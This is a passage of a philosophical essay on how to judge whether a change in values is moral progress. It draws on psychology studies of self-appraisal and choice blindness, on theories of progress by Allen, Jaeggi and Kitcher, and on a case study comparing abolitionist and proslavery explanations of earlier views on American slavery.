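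These results suggest that former members learn how to explain their past partly from the people they meet when they leave, much as converts learn from the people they meet when they join. But relatives were probably more likely to hire a deprogrammer when a group was treating someone badly, so some of the difference may reflect how the group treated its members.

The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi accused scholars of new religions of being too suspicious of former members. He pointed out that where a group ended in disaster, hostile outsiders had been closer to the truth than sympathetic researchers. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had fled the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown in Guyana, said in a sworn statement that its leader was rehearsing a mass suicide. More than 900 people died there that November. Anyone who had dismissed her statement as an atrocity tale would have been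 badly mistaken.

Wilson's critics and supporters are partly talking about different things. A former member reports what happened and explains why he used to believe. Others can often check the report, as the American government could have checked Layton's. The explanation deserves no more trust than a convert's, although comparison can help test it too. Eileen Barker studied people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain and found that about nine in ten didn't join. If the workshops had been irresistible, most would have joined.

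### How easily people disparage their former selves

Converts and leavers have groups that help them tell their stories, but people without a group also tend to tell stories in which they have improved. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, report six studies of how people compare their present and past selves. In one design, participants rated themselves on 12 characteristics, first as they were now and then as they had been two months earlier, at the start of term. The researchers told some of them to "think all the way back" to that time and others to think of it as the recent past. Those who thought of it as recent saw little change in themselves, while those who thought of it as long ago rated their earlier selves lower, although the same two months had passed.

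Another of the studies compared such memories with ratings that people had made at the time. Participants remembered themselves as worse than they were now, even where the earlier ratings showed no improvement. In two more studies, people saw greater improvement in themselves than in their acquaintances or siblings over the same period. Wilson and Ross think people do this to keep a good opinion of themselves. Admitting past faults lets people feel they have grown without claiming to be perfect now.

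Later researchers found something similar with moral conduct. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2017), in *I'm Not the Person I Used to Be*, asked 48 young adults to recall lies they had told and lies others had told them. People judged their own older lies to be worse than their recent ones. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2018), in *Remembering moral and immoral actions in constructing the self*, asked 90 people to recall three wrongs and three good deeds from the past ten years. Participants agreed more strongly that they were now a different person when thinking of a wrong than when thinking of a good deed, by about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was still about 1.3 points after the researchers allowed for how long ago each act took place. There was no such gap when people recalled what others had done.

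Some of these people may really have improved, and a reformed liar ought to think badly of his old lies. The comparison with ratings made at the time is therefore the most telling result, because it found that people felt they had improved even when the ratings showed no sign of it.

The finding isn't completely secure. In *Change Over Time*, an undated student paper, Lawson repeated the design with 80 students and a gap of three and a half months and found no general tendency to disparage past selves, though the students did rate their earlier selves lower on positive traits. A small student project is weak evidence against six published studies.

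Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, raise a doubt about the cause. Their model assumes that people have more good traits than bad ones, but that bad traits are more varied. If so, the traits someone shares with his former self will mostly be good, while those that differ will more often be bad.

It makes little difference to the judge which explanation is right. If Baldwin and colleagues are right, even a modest and honest person who looks for what has changed in himself, as the asymmetry test requires, will tend to find fault with his earlier self. We would expect the older customs officer to call his younger self naive whether or not he had improved, so his remark should hardly change the odds in the arithmetic used earlier to compare explanations.

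### Defending answers they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed how readily people can defend a moral view that isn't theirs. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles from 1 to 9, while the others rated 12 statements about current controversies. One of these was that the government ought to forbid using large-scale email surveillance to fight crime and terrorism.

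The clipboard was rigged to reverse some of the statements participants had rated. A slip of paper carrying those statements lay over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to a patch of glue there and came off, exposing the opposite statements beside the participants' own ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that the government should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain each one.

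Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversed answers, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. The researchers removed any mention of how each person had answered from the transcripts, and three raters then read them to determine what people had argued. The raters unanimously judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

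The people who missed the reversals weren't indifferent, since the trick had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but even those who had chosen 1 or 9 missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice than others. Politically active participants were more likely to notice reversals on current controversies than on general principles.

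Other researchers have used the same kind of trick, known as choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that it has worked in various domains, and that immediately afterwards people may come to like the rejected option more. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* extended the method to politics.

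Hall and colleagues' result bears only indirectly on the asymmetry test, because they didn't ask anyone to explain a former self. It shows that a fluent defence of a view is poor evidence that the speaker came to hold it for the reasons he gives. They also suggest, more charitably, that most people see some merit on both sides of a hard question and can argue for either. Even so, the older officer has reason to worry, because if defending an answer makes people like it more, he may have talked himself into his opinion by justifying each bottle after the fact.

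### Progress as a reason to rule other people

Whole societies also tell stories in which they have improved. Hegel described world history as the growth of freedom through four stages, from the despotism of China, India and Persia, through Greece and Rome, to the German world of his own day. A follower of Hegel could explain both what was wrong with Asian societies and why their members accepted them by saying that those societies were at an earlier stage. Europeans used such accounts, which the people they conquered had no part in writing, to justify conquest as a "civilizing mission".

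In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen argues that this problem survives in much gentler theories. Her main targets are Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, who criticize modern societies by standards they believe modern Europe developed through a long process of learning. She objects that anyone who thinks this way has already placed people with other traditions at an earlier stage of the same process. Postcolonial writers add that this account of European learning is incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Anibal Quijano argues that Europeans built modern Europe with the unpaid labour of American Indians, black people and mestizos, and with their mining and farming techniques.

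Allen wants people to keep trying to improve the world, and thinks we can hope for future progress without claiming that our own history has been progress. She recommends "unlearning", by which she means treating our own point of view as a product of history and becoming less certain of it.

Rainer Forst and others reply that without some measure of progress we couldn't say that abolishing slavery was an improvement, and critics of colonial rule presumably think that ending it was one. Buchanan and Powell accept that people have committed many crimes in the name of moral progress. They conclude that any account of progress should be provisional, partly because that makes the arrogance behind such crimes less likely. Allen can accept much of this, since she too keeps freedom and equality, but she denies that we are entitled to them because we have learned more than everybody else.

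Allen's criticism identifies a way of misusing the asymmetry test, although the fact that an idea served colonial officials doesn't show that it is false. The colonial official explained the error of the people he ruled, then supplied their side of the argument himself instead of getting it from them. They had their own explanations of the change, including his interest in their land. Where conquest has destroyed the records, a judge applying the test may be unable to recover what such people thought. She should then say that she has no verdict, because missing records are no evidence that holders of the earlier view had nothing to say.

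### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft. When Jim says he will buy his wife's freedom and then buy or steal their children, Huck is shocked that Jim would take children from an owner who has done Huck no harm. Huck sets off in a canoe to report him. But when two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck says the man is white, and then lets them believe there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Since he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

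Jonathan Bennett discusses the episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of are against what he does, and he concludes that he is weak.

The asymmetry test seems to give a terrible answer here. Huck can't say what is wrong with slavery, but his neighbours can easily explain what is wrong with him by pointing to his drunken father and the bad company he has been keeping, and he would agree with them. When only the holders of the earlier view can explain the change, the test suggests corruption. A defender might reply that the test doesn't apply because Huck has changed his conduct and not his values. The principles he would recite haven't changed, but he has come to care about Jim in a way that they forbid, and it would be odd to say that this has nothing to do with what he values.

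Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck acts for good moral reasons without knowing that they are good. On her reading, he sees day after day on the raft that Jim has hopes and fears like his own, and he responds to Jim as a person even though he couldn't defend doing so. The novel gives this reading some support. When Huck hears Jim grieve for his family, he decides that Jim cares for them as much as white people care for theirs, and adds, "It don't seem natural, but I reckon it's so." Huck has noticed an anomaly for the view he grew up with, but he doesn't see what follows from it.

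It is less clear how far Huck's change goes. Later he makes up a steamboat accident in which a black man died, and says that nobody was hurt. He may only be telling a white woman what she expects to hear. But if he would protect Jim and turn in a runaway he didn't know, he is loyal to a friend and hasn't yet come to a better view of slavery.

Bennett advises us to keep our principles open to correction by our sympathies, while remembering that our sympathies can be wrong too. He gives the example of a mother whose sick child screams when she hands him to the doctor, and who would be wrong to give way. He also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who told SS leaders in 1943 that they had seen heaps of corpses and had nevertheless remained "decent". Himmler's men could feel sympathy for their victims, but the doctrine he taught them explained this feeling away as a weakness to overcome, when it should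 have made them doubt the doctrine.

The test can handle Huck's case if the judge reads the test carefully. It requires that someone who holds the later view can explain the earlier error, and that person doesn't have to be Huck. Abolitionists had been explaining the error for decades before the story is set. His neighbours' account also leaves out what Huck noticed about Jim. They would have to say that the grief Huck heard Jim express for his children wasn't real.

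In a harder case, nobody can yet give the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Nagel's view that some moral reasons, including those for freedom of religion, were out of reach for people under feudalism because they lacked the necessary ideas, however well they reasoned. If he is right, people who took a first step towards such an idea would have failed the test for as long as the idea was missing. The judge can guard against this only by treating a failure as a verdict for its time, as she does with a verdict of progress.

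### Adding a condition on how the change came about

The main remedy for false passes is to look at how people changed as well as what they can say afterwards. The judge can also require that they were able to learn the relevant facts, hear good objections, and go back if the new view disappointed them. The young woman in the sect fails this condition if the elders keep her from her brother. The older officer also does badly, since he worked among men who all took gifts and treated any objection as a criticism of themselves.

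Buchanan and Powell offer a fuller list of conditions that they think make judgements about progress more reliable. People should have good factual information, including about what happens when others live by the norm. They should also be able to argue without shutting out other points of view, know how earlier norms were revised, and guard against predictable biases. One such bias comes from inequality. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's account of a letter that an aristocrat in France before the Revolution wrote to her daughter. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions with approval that the authorities had broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others.

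Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in Berlin, judges moral change mainly by its process. She treats ways of living together, such as a kind of family or economy, as attempts to solve problems, which run into crises when they stop working. On her account, people make progress when they solve a problem in a way that takes account of what went wrong before and leaves them better able to learn from the next problem. Regression is a blockage in this learning, in which people deny that there is a problem or lose the ability to see it, so it needn't involve returning to an earlier state. If the customs service stopped recording importers' complaints, it would be regressing in this sense even if no officer took more gifts than before.

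Jaeggi's account needs a way to tell real problems from spurious ones. The elders of a sect may have learned a great deal about keeping members from leaving, and may see this as solving a problem. She can answer that they solved it by stopping other people from learning. That seems right, but it shows that anyone applying the account has to ask whose learning counts.

Kitcher's answer is that everyone affected counts. In his ideal conversation, they all take part, have the best available information, and regard one another as equals and with sympathy. Someone raises a situation they want relief from. If the others agree that it is urgent, they look for a response that everyone affected would accept. According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Kitcher counts a change as progress if people would keep it through an indefinitely long series of such conversations. No actual meeting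 comes close to this, and he suggests that a person deliberating alone should try to follow the course such a conversation would take.

The conversation Kitcher describes would catch many false passes, since the sect would have to hear from the brother, and the colonial official from the people he ruled. But it works only if someone complains, and where women have come to accept narrow lives, nobody does. Kitcher therefore recommends that societies reassess such restrictions from time to time even when no one objects. The paper argues that he can't justify this if the conversation is the only standard of progress, because without a complaint there is nothing to correct. We would need a standard outside the conversation to say that anything was wrong.

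Elizabeth Anderson doubts that calm discussion is enough, even when people complain. She thinks that people with unaccountable power are often blind to the wrongs they do, and that better arguments rarely change this. Protest and other forms of contention can force them to think again. Anyone who judged moral changes only by whether polite debate produced them would therefore misjudge many improvements.

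A defender of either view must also say how we know which processes are good. Kitcher learns about the ideal conversation by studying clear cases of progress, such as the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. But people with the later values picked those cases, so a condition drawn from them may favour the later view in advance. Buchanan and Powell similarly claim that people can best judge whether human rights are progress in societies that already respect them to some extent. This circularity is less damaging than it looks, because we can see why such conditions help without relying on modern moral values. People who investigate plane crashes, for example, also do better when they have good information and let junior staff speak.

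### When a good process ends badly

John Rawls distinguished procedures by how they relate to a fair result. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because the jury aims at a correct verdict and sometimes misses it. A fair bet is a pure procedure, because there is no separate standard for who ought to win, and whoever wins fairly is entitled to the money. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reads Kitcher as treating moral progress like the bet, so that a good enough conversation can't reach a wrong conclusion. The paper doubts that this captures what we mean by moral progress, and the judge has a simpler reason to prefer the comparison with a trial.

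Suppose the port holds a meeting about gifts where all the officers and importers come, see the records and listen to each other. They agree to allow small presents. Three years later it turns out that smugglers have been sending presents too, and that people in distant towns have been buying unsafe medicines. Nobody at the meeting was dishonest or could have identified the victims, but the change was still for the worse. Buchanan and Powell admit that changes they might otherwise welcome can turn out this way. They say that, once all the consequences are known, giving up the norm against unmarried women having children may not have been progress in unjust societies that leave poor mothers without support.

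Even a very good process will sometimes go wrong if people use it often enough. If ten successive changes each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being an improvement, the chance that all ten are improvements is about 35 per cent. Jaeggi and Kitcher could both reply that a good process lets people discover mistakes and undo them, as the port can when it learns about the smugglers. That is a strong reason to prefer such a process, but it doesn't make each result right.

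A bad process can also lead to a good change in values. Huck had no chance to discuss slavery with anyone who opposed it, so a judge who required open debate would reject his change of view. But he did have long, close contact with Jim, the person his old view was about, away from people who would have told him what to think. Open debate is therefore more useful as evidence than as an absolute requirement. When people change their values in isolation, or under the eye of someone who benefits from the change, the judge should want much better explanations from them than usual.

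### Judges who did not go through the change

Someone who has changed is a questionable judge of the change, and so is his earlier self. In studies of memory, Wilson and Ross found that people see less improvement in their siblings and acquaintances than in themselves, and Stanley and colleagues found that thinking of other people's wrongs didn't give people the same sense of change as thinking of their own. An old friend of the customs officer may therefore judge his development better than he can, provided the friend doesn't also take gifts.

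Outsiders have values of their own. The sociologists who studied converts had not joined or left the groups themselves, yet they disagreed about whom to believe. Most people alive today also hold the later view on the large historical changes, so a random panel would repeat that view. The judge should choose people who differ in their beliefs and in what they stand to gain. It also helps to ask them which explanation fits the facts better rather than which values they prefer, since the latter would mostly reveal the values they already hold.

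She can borrow a precaution from Hall and colleagues, whose raters didn't know which way a speaker had originally answered. Suppose she tells 20 readers about an officer who used to refuse gifts, now accepts them, and explains that he was once naive. She tells another 20 about an officer who made the opposite change and explains that he was once greedy. At least one of these changes isn't progress. If 15 readers in each group say that their officer has grown wiser, they are responding to the way people talk about their past, and she can ignore both verdicts. If 15 approve of one change and only four approve of the other, the difference reflects the readers' view of gifts or the quality of the explanations. She can find out which by giving new readers the same explanations with the subject of gifts disguised.

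The following signs should make her suspect that the test has gone wrong.

| Sign | Failure it points to | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Believers can't describe a doubter who has good reasons | Their explanation would fit any doubter | False pass |
| Someone's story about his past closely matches the one his new companions tell | He learned the story from them | False pass |
| He disparages his former self, but records from the time show no such fault | He sees improvement that didn't happen | False pass |
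| He defends his view fluently but gives reasons he couldn't have had when he adopted it | He found the reasons afterwards | False pass |
| Only those who gained from the change have told its history | The earlier view's best account is missing | False pass |
| Nobody could object safely or go back | Mistakes had no chance to come to light | False pass |
| Someone feels guilty about his new conduct but keeps noticing facts that his old view can't explain | He has no words yet for what he has understood | False failure |
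| The people who could explain the old error had no schooling, no press or no hearing | The explanation exists, but the judge hasn't heard it | False failure |
| Nobody complains | People may be content, or may not be able to imagine anything else | Either |

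## Two opposite changes over American slavery, put to the test

According to *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015), Protestants once broadly agreed that slavery was a tolerable evil, but that agreement broke down in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some Protestants opposed slavery more and more forcefully, while others defended it more and more idealistically. In the United States, people on both sides thought they had understood something their grandparents had missed. They can't both have been right, so the asymmetry test ought to tell them apart.

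### Three views of slavery

Thomas Jefferson owned slaves all his adult life and condemned slavery in print. In *Query XVIII*, a chapter of his 1780s book on Virginia, he wrote that masters' children watch a parent rage at a slave and then try out the same rage on smaller slaves. He thought slavery also made masters idle, since nobody in a warm climate will work if he can make someone else do it. He trembled for his country when he reflected "that God is just", and he hoped that masters would consent to a total emancipation.

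In an earlier chapter of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson explains why he opposed freeing enslaved people without settling them somewhere else. He expected white people's prejudices and black people's memories of their injuries to end in a war of extermination. He also suspected that black people were naturally inferior in body and mind. In 1820 he wrote that Americans had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold it nor safely let it go. According to Theories of Race's *Thomas Jefferson*, he still owned 130 people when he died, and their sale helped pay his debts.

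The founders of the American Anti-Slavery Society rejected this patience in 1833. They declared that anyone who held a human being as property was a man-stealer in the Bible's sense. They demanded immediate freedom for all slaves, without compensating the owners or sending the freed people abroad.

Four years later John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". He argued in *Speech on Abolition Petitions* that in every wealthy society one group has lived on the labour of another. He thought the South's slaves kept more of what they produced than most labourers, and got kinder care when they were old or ill. He also thought slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital. The Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh went further in *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* (1857). The slaves without masters in his title are free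 workers, whom he thought worse off than southern slaves. He urged southerners to defend slavery as a principle, whatever the slave's colour.

| | The earlier view | Abolitionism | The positive-good view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its holders claim | Slavery is unjust, but ending it now would be more dangerous than keeping it | Nobody may own a human being, so every slave has a right to freedom now | Slavery is good for master and slave alike |
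| A problem they admit | They keep people in a condition that they think God condemns | Good men in the Bible owned slaves | Slaves keep running away |
| What they expect if masters free everyone at once | War between the races | Peace, and freed people who work willingly for wages | War between the races, and ruin |
| A question they have trouble answering | When will it ever be safe? | Who supports a free worker who is old or ill? | Why does no free worker ask to become a slave? |

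### How abolitionists explained the earlier view

According to Furman University's *William Henry Brisbane*, Brisbane, a Baptist minister from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, was editing a Baptist newspaper in 1835 and attacking Christians who opposed slavery. He tried to refute Francis Wayland, a prominent antislavery Baptist educator, but couldn't. The more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile it with owning people. He was arrested twice and threatened by a mob. He freed his slaves and moved to Ohio, where he published a speech in 1840 explaining why he had turned against slavery.

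Brisbane comes close to meeting MacIntyre's conditions for ending a crisis. He had a problem by his own standards, since he accepted the Bible's authority both before and after his change. Fitting the solution into the history of his tradition was harder. *The Problem of Moral Progress* describes how moderates such as Wayland and the Boston minister William Ellery Channing, who could not find slavery condemned in the letter of the Bible, argued that it had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin. Their argument was unorthodox, and a slaveholder could fairly say that they made it because they needed it. Brisbane later wrote a book arguing that the Bible itself refutes slavery.

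Abolitionists also had to explain why so many devout people had seen nothing wrong with slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* tells the story of John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace" and captained slave ships, where he tortured and killed captives. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about it. He looked back in horror only later, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Anderson's point about the blindness of unaccountable power covers cases like his, since his captives could have told him what was wrong but had no way to hold him to account. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she adds that the powerful go on thinking everybody accepts their rules because the people under them can't safely object.

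Smyth would ask whether this explanation applies equally to abolitionists, who had interests of their own. It applies less to Brisbane, who gave up his property and home. Newton's case is weaker evidence. He condemned the trade long after he left it, when many people around him were also condemning it, so his change may have been partly drift.

There may also be less error to explain than abolitionists thought. The historian Christopher Brown told the Revolution 250 Podcast that people need no great insight to realize that slavery is wrong, and that the real puzzle is the gap between their feelings and their actions. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he attributes the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. On this account, abolitionists shared Jefferson's belief that slavery was wrong but were willing to give up more for it. That is still a difference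 in values. Even if someone had convinced Jefferson that freeing his slaves was safe, he probably wouldn't have freed most of them, given his debts and the way he lived.

### What holders of the earlier view could say in reply

A Virginian who still held Jefferson's views could easily explain the abolitionists. Most of them lived in the North, would lose nothing by emancipation, and could feel righteous about other people's sins. Calhoun added that their opinion had started among "the ignorant, the weak, the young, and the thoughtless" and had since taken hold in churches, schools and much of the press.

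This explanation has some basis, since many northern abolitionists had never seen a plantation. But it doesn't account for Brisbane, or for Sarah and Angelina Grimké, the daughters of a slaveholding judge in Charleston, who became two of the best-known speakers against slavery. It also doesn't account for the people who had escaped from slavery and spoke against it.

The Virginian's better argument was that immediate emancipation would cause a race war. If so, abolitionists were reckless, however right they were that slavery was a sin. The British were about to test this prediction.

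### The British experiment

Abolitionists in Britain had spent decades persuading the public through pamphlets, sermons, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar (HistPhil, 2023). By the 1830s about a fifth of British adults had signed a petition against slavery. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. In August 1834 more than 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies became "apprentices", who still had to work for their former masters for most of the week. They became fully free in 1838.

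Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, in which people tested moral principles by trying to live by them. Slaveholders predicted violence and said freed people wouldn't work without compulsion. Many abolitionists predicted they would work better without it. The historian Allen Guelzo, reviewing a book by Seymour Drescher, says the abolitionists wanted to prove Adam Smith's claim that self-interest makes free labour superior, although the early results from Haiti and Sierra Leone were discouraging.

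Abolitionists also shared some of the slaveholders' doubts. The Acton Institute quotes William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign, writing in 1807 that slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. According to EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, most Britons who supported emancipation assumed that slavery had kept people from learning the value of wages. Apprenticeship was supposed to teach them that value.

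No war followed. The islands' economies are harder to judge. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* says that many freed people left the sugar estates to farm unsettled land for themselves, that the estates became less productive, and that free workers cost more and were less reliable than slaves. Planters took this as proof that they had been right. But output held up much better in Barbados and Antigua, where unsettled land was scarce, than in Jamaica, where it was plentiful. If freed people had disliked work itself, the supply of land would have made less difference. They seem to have preferred working for themselves, as most farmers do.

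Slaveholders were wrong that emancipation would bring war and that freed people wouldn't work, but largely right that the sugar industry would suffer. Abolitionists correctly predicted peace but were wrong that free labour would be cheaper. Each side read the results selectively. Channing says in *Emancipation* that he began writing it out of delight at a Quaker visitor's account of the freed islands, while slaveholders quoted the export figures.

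Anderson argues that freed people's disputes with planters over the terms of work shaped what freedom came to mean, and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. They won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the basis of moral argument alone. Someone who judged emancipation only by sugar production would miss this, because they would be assuming that freed people worked in order to supply sugar.

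People who held the earlier view had agreed that slavery was unjust and had given the danger of war as their reason for waiting to end it. The peace in Jamaica after emancipation therefore mattered more to them than the effect on sugar production. They could still object that white southerners were far more numerous than white Jamaicans and would fight to keep their slaves, but then the masters would be the source of the danger.

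### Whether money ended British slavery

A debunking explanation of abolition would threaten the case. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when it stopped being useful. On his account, the sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution, and the new industrialists wanted to end the planters' protected market. If he was right, the British might have abolished slavery at that time whether or not it was wrong.

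Drescher answered Williams in 1977 with *Econocide*, a word he coined to suggest economic suicide. Drawing on trade figures, he argued that the West Indian colonies were as important to British trade when Parliament banned the slave trade as they had ever been, and that they had new land to expand into. Drescher (2011), *Antislavery Debates*, notes that Williams had relied mainly on a 1928 study, and names historians who still disagree with *Econocide*. It also cites useful evidence from Joseph Inikori, who has no wish to help Drescher and defends another of Williams's theses, on how slavery helped to pay for British industry. Inikori describes trade with the slave-based Atlantic economies as the most dynamic part of English overseas trade until 1850.

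The critics may still be right about particular groups who gained. Parliament also paid slaveholders about £20 million in compensation, which may help explain why they gave way. Recent historians cited in The Conversation credit the 1833 law to political crises that split the Tories, and to resistance by slaves in the Caribbean that convinced legislators that slavery couldn't last. These are explanations of why the law changed, but the Tory split doesn't explain why a fifth of adults signed petitions.

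The historian David Brion Davis proposed a subtler connection with money in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). He accepted that the reformers were sincere. But many of them were merchants and manufacturers, and he argued that by treating slavery as the great wrong of their time, they made wage labour at home look like freedom. This served their class even if they didn't intend it.

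Thomas Haskell objected in 1985 that class interest could explain what the reformers overlooked, but not why they began to care about strangers overseas. He thought the market had changed how they reasoned, because people who trade over long distances learn to keep promises and to trace the remote effects of what they do. In his example, we seldom feel guilty about a starving stranger in another country while we have no ordinary way to reach him, but once we have one, leaving him to starve begins to seem like something we have done. Davis replied that Haskell was reasoning from abstractions about markets instead of from the history of the reformers. The Dutch are also an awkward case for Haskell, because they were among the most commercial people in Europe but produced hardly any antislavery movement.

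Williams's explanation would undermine the abolitionists' belief. Haskell's would support it, since in his account something that earlier generations lacked improved the abolitionists' judgement, which is the kind of contrast Smyth asks for. Davis's doesn't affect the belief about slavery, but it undermines the reformers' comfortable beliefs about factories. Anderson finds a similar bias in the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women at once but thought that most slaves should wait decades for freedom so that their owners wouldn't lose their fortunes.

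### How defenders explained Jefferson's mistake

Holders of the positive-good view also had an explanation of why others had been wrong. In 1838 Calhoun told the Senate that many southerners had once thought slavery a moral and political evil, but that this "folly and delusion" had gone. He said abolitionist attacks had forced them to look at slavery closely. Ten years later he blamed the Declaration of Independence. He said its claim that all men are created equal had taken such hold of Jefferson that he misunderstood the relation between the races. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the new Confederacy, said that Jefferson's generation had wrongly assumed the races were equal. He compared the slow acceptance of his own view to the reception of Galileo.

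The account has the form the test requires, but it is wrong about Jefferson. He suspected that black people were inferior and condemned slavery anyway, so his condemnation didn't rest on a belief in equal abilities. His complaints in *Query XVIII* are mostly about what he had seen in the houses of people he knew. Calhoun says nothing about the child who learns to rage at slaves, the observation a defender of slavery most needed to explain away.

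Jefferson's complaints also help explain Calhoun's defense of slavery. Jefferson wrote that children imitate what they see, and that a man would have to be "a prodigy" to grow up among slaves without damage to his morals. Calhoun was a small child in a slaveholding family at the time. The United States had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and over two million by 1830, and cotton had made them far more valuable. Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, and abolitionists began flooding Congress with petitions a few years later. People who profited from slavery, feared their slaves and heard themselves called sinners had strong reasons to want a doctrine that slavery was not a sin.

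Jefferson also profited from slavery, so profit alone can't explain the difference between him and Calhoun. But Jefferson condemned slavery, and we usually give more weight to an admission against the speaker's own interest. His account of how being a slave master spoils a person's judgement also came fifty years before Calhoun's speech, so he didn't devise it to fit Calhoun.

People who have examined their beliefs and found better ones usually welcome an argument. Calhoun would say that southerners under attack had done this, but he asked the Senate not to receive the petitions at all, because even an unquestionable right "may be rendered doubtful" once people debate it. Brisbane's arrests show what could happen to a southerner who changed his mind in public. In the North, William Lloyd Garrison printed proslavery writings in a regular column of his abolitionist newspaper, *The Liberator*,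 and in 1855 Fitzhugh was able to lecture in New Haven on the failure of free society. Northern mobs did attack abolitionists, so the North was not a model of open debate either.

### The reading laws and the running-away disease

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838. In a speech in Rochester, New York, in July 1852, he said he did not need to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had already conceded it. As evidence, he cited Southern laws that imposed heavy penalties for teaching slaves to read. He said he would agree to argue the point when someone could show him such laws about the beasts of the field.

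Even if the laws were there to keep out abolitionist pamphlets, as a slaveholder could answer, a pamphlet can stir up only someone who follows its argument and recognizes his own life in it. A planter who believed Calhoun's claim that slavery had improved black people "morally and intellectually" had no reason to make their schooling a crime. Douglass heard the real reason as a boy. In his 1845 autobiography, his master tells his own wife to stop teaching Douglass to read, because it would "forever unfit him to be a slave".

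Escapes were the most damaging anomaly for slavery's defenders, because contented people with kind masters don't usually risk their lives to leave. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, proposed that running away was a disease. He called it drapetomania, from Greek words for a runaway slave and for madness. He believed that God had made black people submissive and that a slave who fled must therefore be ill. He claimed that masters could prevent the illness by treating slaves neither cruelly nor as equals, and he advised whipping those who became sulky without cause.

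Lakatos would have called this a degenerating move, since Cartwright changed the theory only to accommodate a fact that counted against it. In his advice on prevention, Cartwright blamed cruelty when a slave ran from a harsh master and familiarity when he ran from a mild one, so no escape could count against slavery. Slaves also broke tools and ruined crops, which Anderson describes as resistance. Cartwright attributed this to a second disease, which he said was more common among free black people.

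Masters who advertised in newspapers for runaway slaves didn't rely on Cartwright's theory, and often guessed that a man had gone to find his wife, or a woman her children. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld and the Grimké sisters had already collected many such notices, in which owners described fugitives by their scars and brands. Slaveholders had written the notices themselves, so they could hardly dismiss them as northern ignorance.

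### Fitzhugh's best argument

Fitzhugh's comparison with wage labour is harder to dismiss. He argued that an employer pays a free worker as little as he can, keeps the rest of what the worker produces, and lays him off when he falls ill or trade is bad. A slaveholder also lives on other people's work, but he has to feed the children, the sick and the old. On his account, hunger drives the free worker harder than any overseer could, and the worker is free to leave only for another employer. Fitzhugh quoted British accounts of children working in mines and factories, which were often accurate.

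Abolitionists had a good answer to the claim that slaves were better off in slavery. Anderson points out that people continually escaped to the North, while no free workers went south and asked for masters. Abraham Lincoln noted privately in the 1850s that nobody who called slavery a good thing ever wanted to become a slave himself. In that decade, Virginia let free black people choose a master. Few applied, and the historian Ted Maris-Wolf found that many of those who did were trying to stay with their families when the state threatened to expel them.

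Ruth and Daniel, who moved in opposite directions between deaf and hearing life, each preferred the life they had moved to. Douglass and Solomon Northup also moved in opposite directions, between slavery and freedom. Douglass was born a slave and became free, while Northup, born free in New York, spent twelve years as a slave in Louisiana after kidnappers sold him in 1841. Both preferred freedom, so adapting to a new life can't explain their preference. Some former slaves did tell interviewers in the 1930s that they had eaten better under slavery. They were old and poor during the Depression, and most of the interviewers were white southerners, which may have shaped their answers. Still, their complaint resembles Fitzhugh's.

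Calhoun also compares the best of one system with the worst of the other when he contrasts the old slave among his family with the pauper in the poorhouse. Between 1790 and 1860 slaveholders moved about a million people from the older southern states to the cotton states, many by sale, and often separated families. And not every master kept his old slaves out of kindness. In 1782 Virginia required owners who freed slaves over 45 to keep supporting them, presumably because lawmakers expected some owners to free people who could no longer work.

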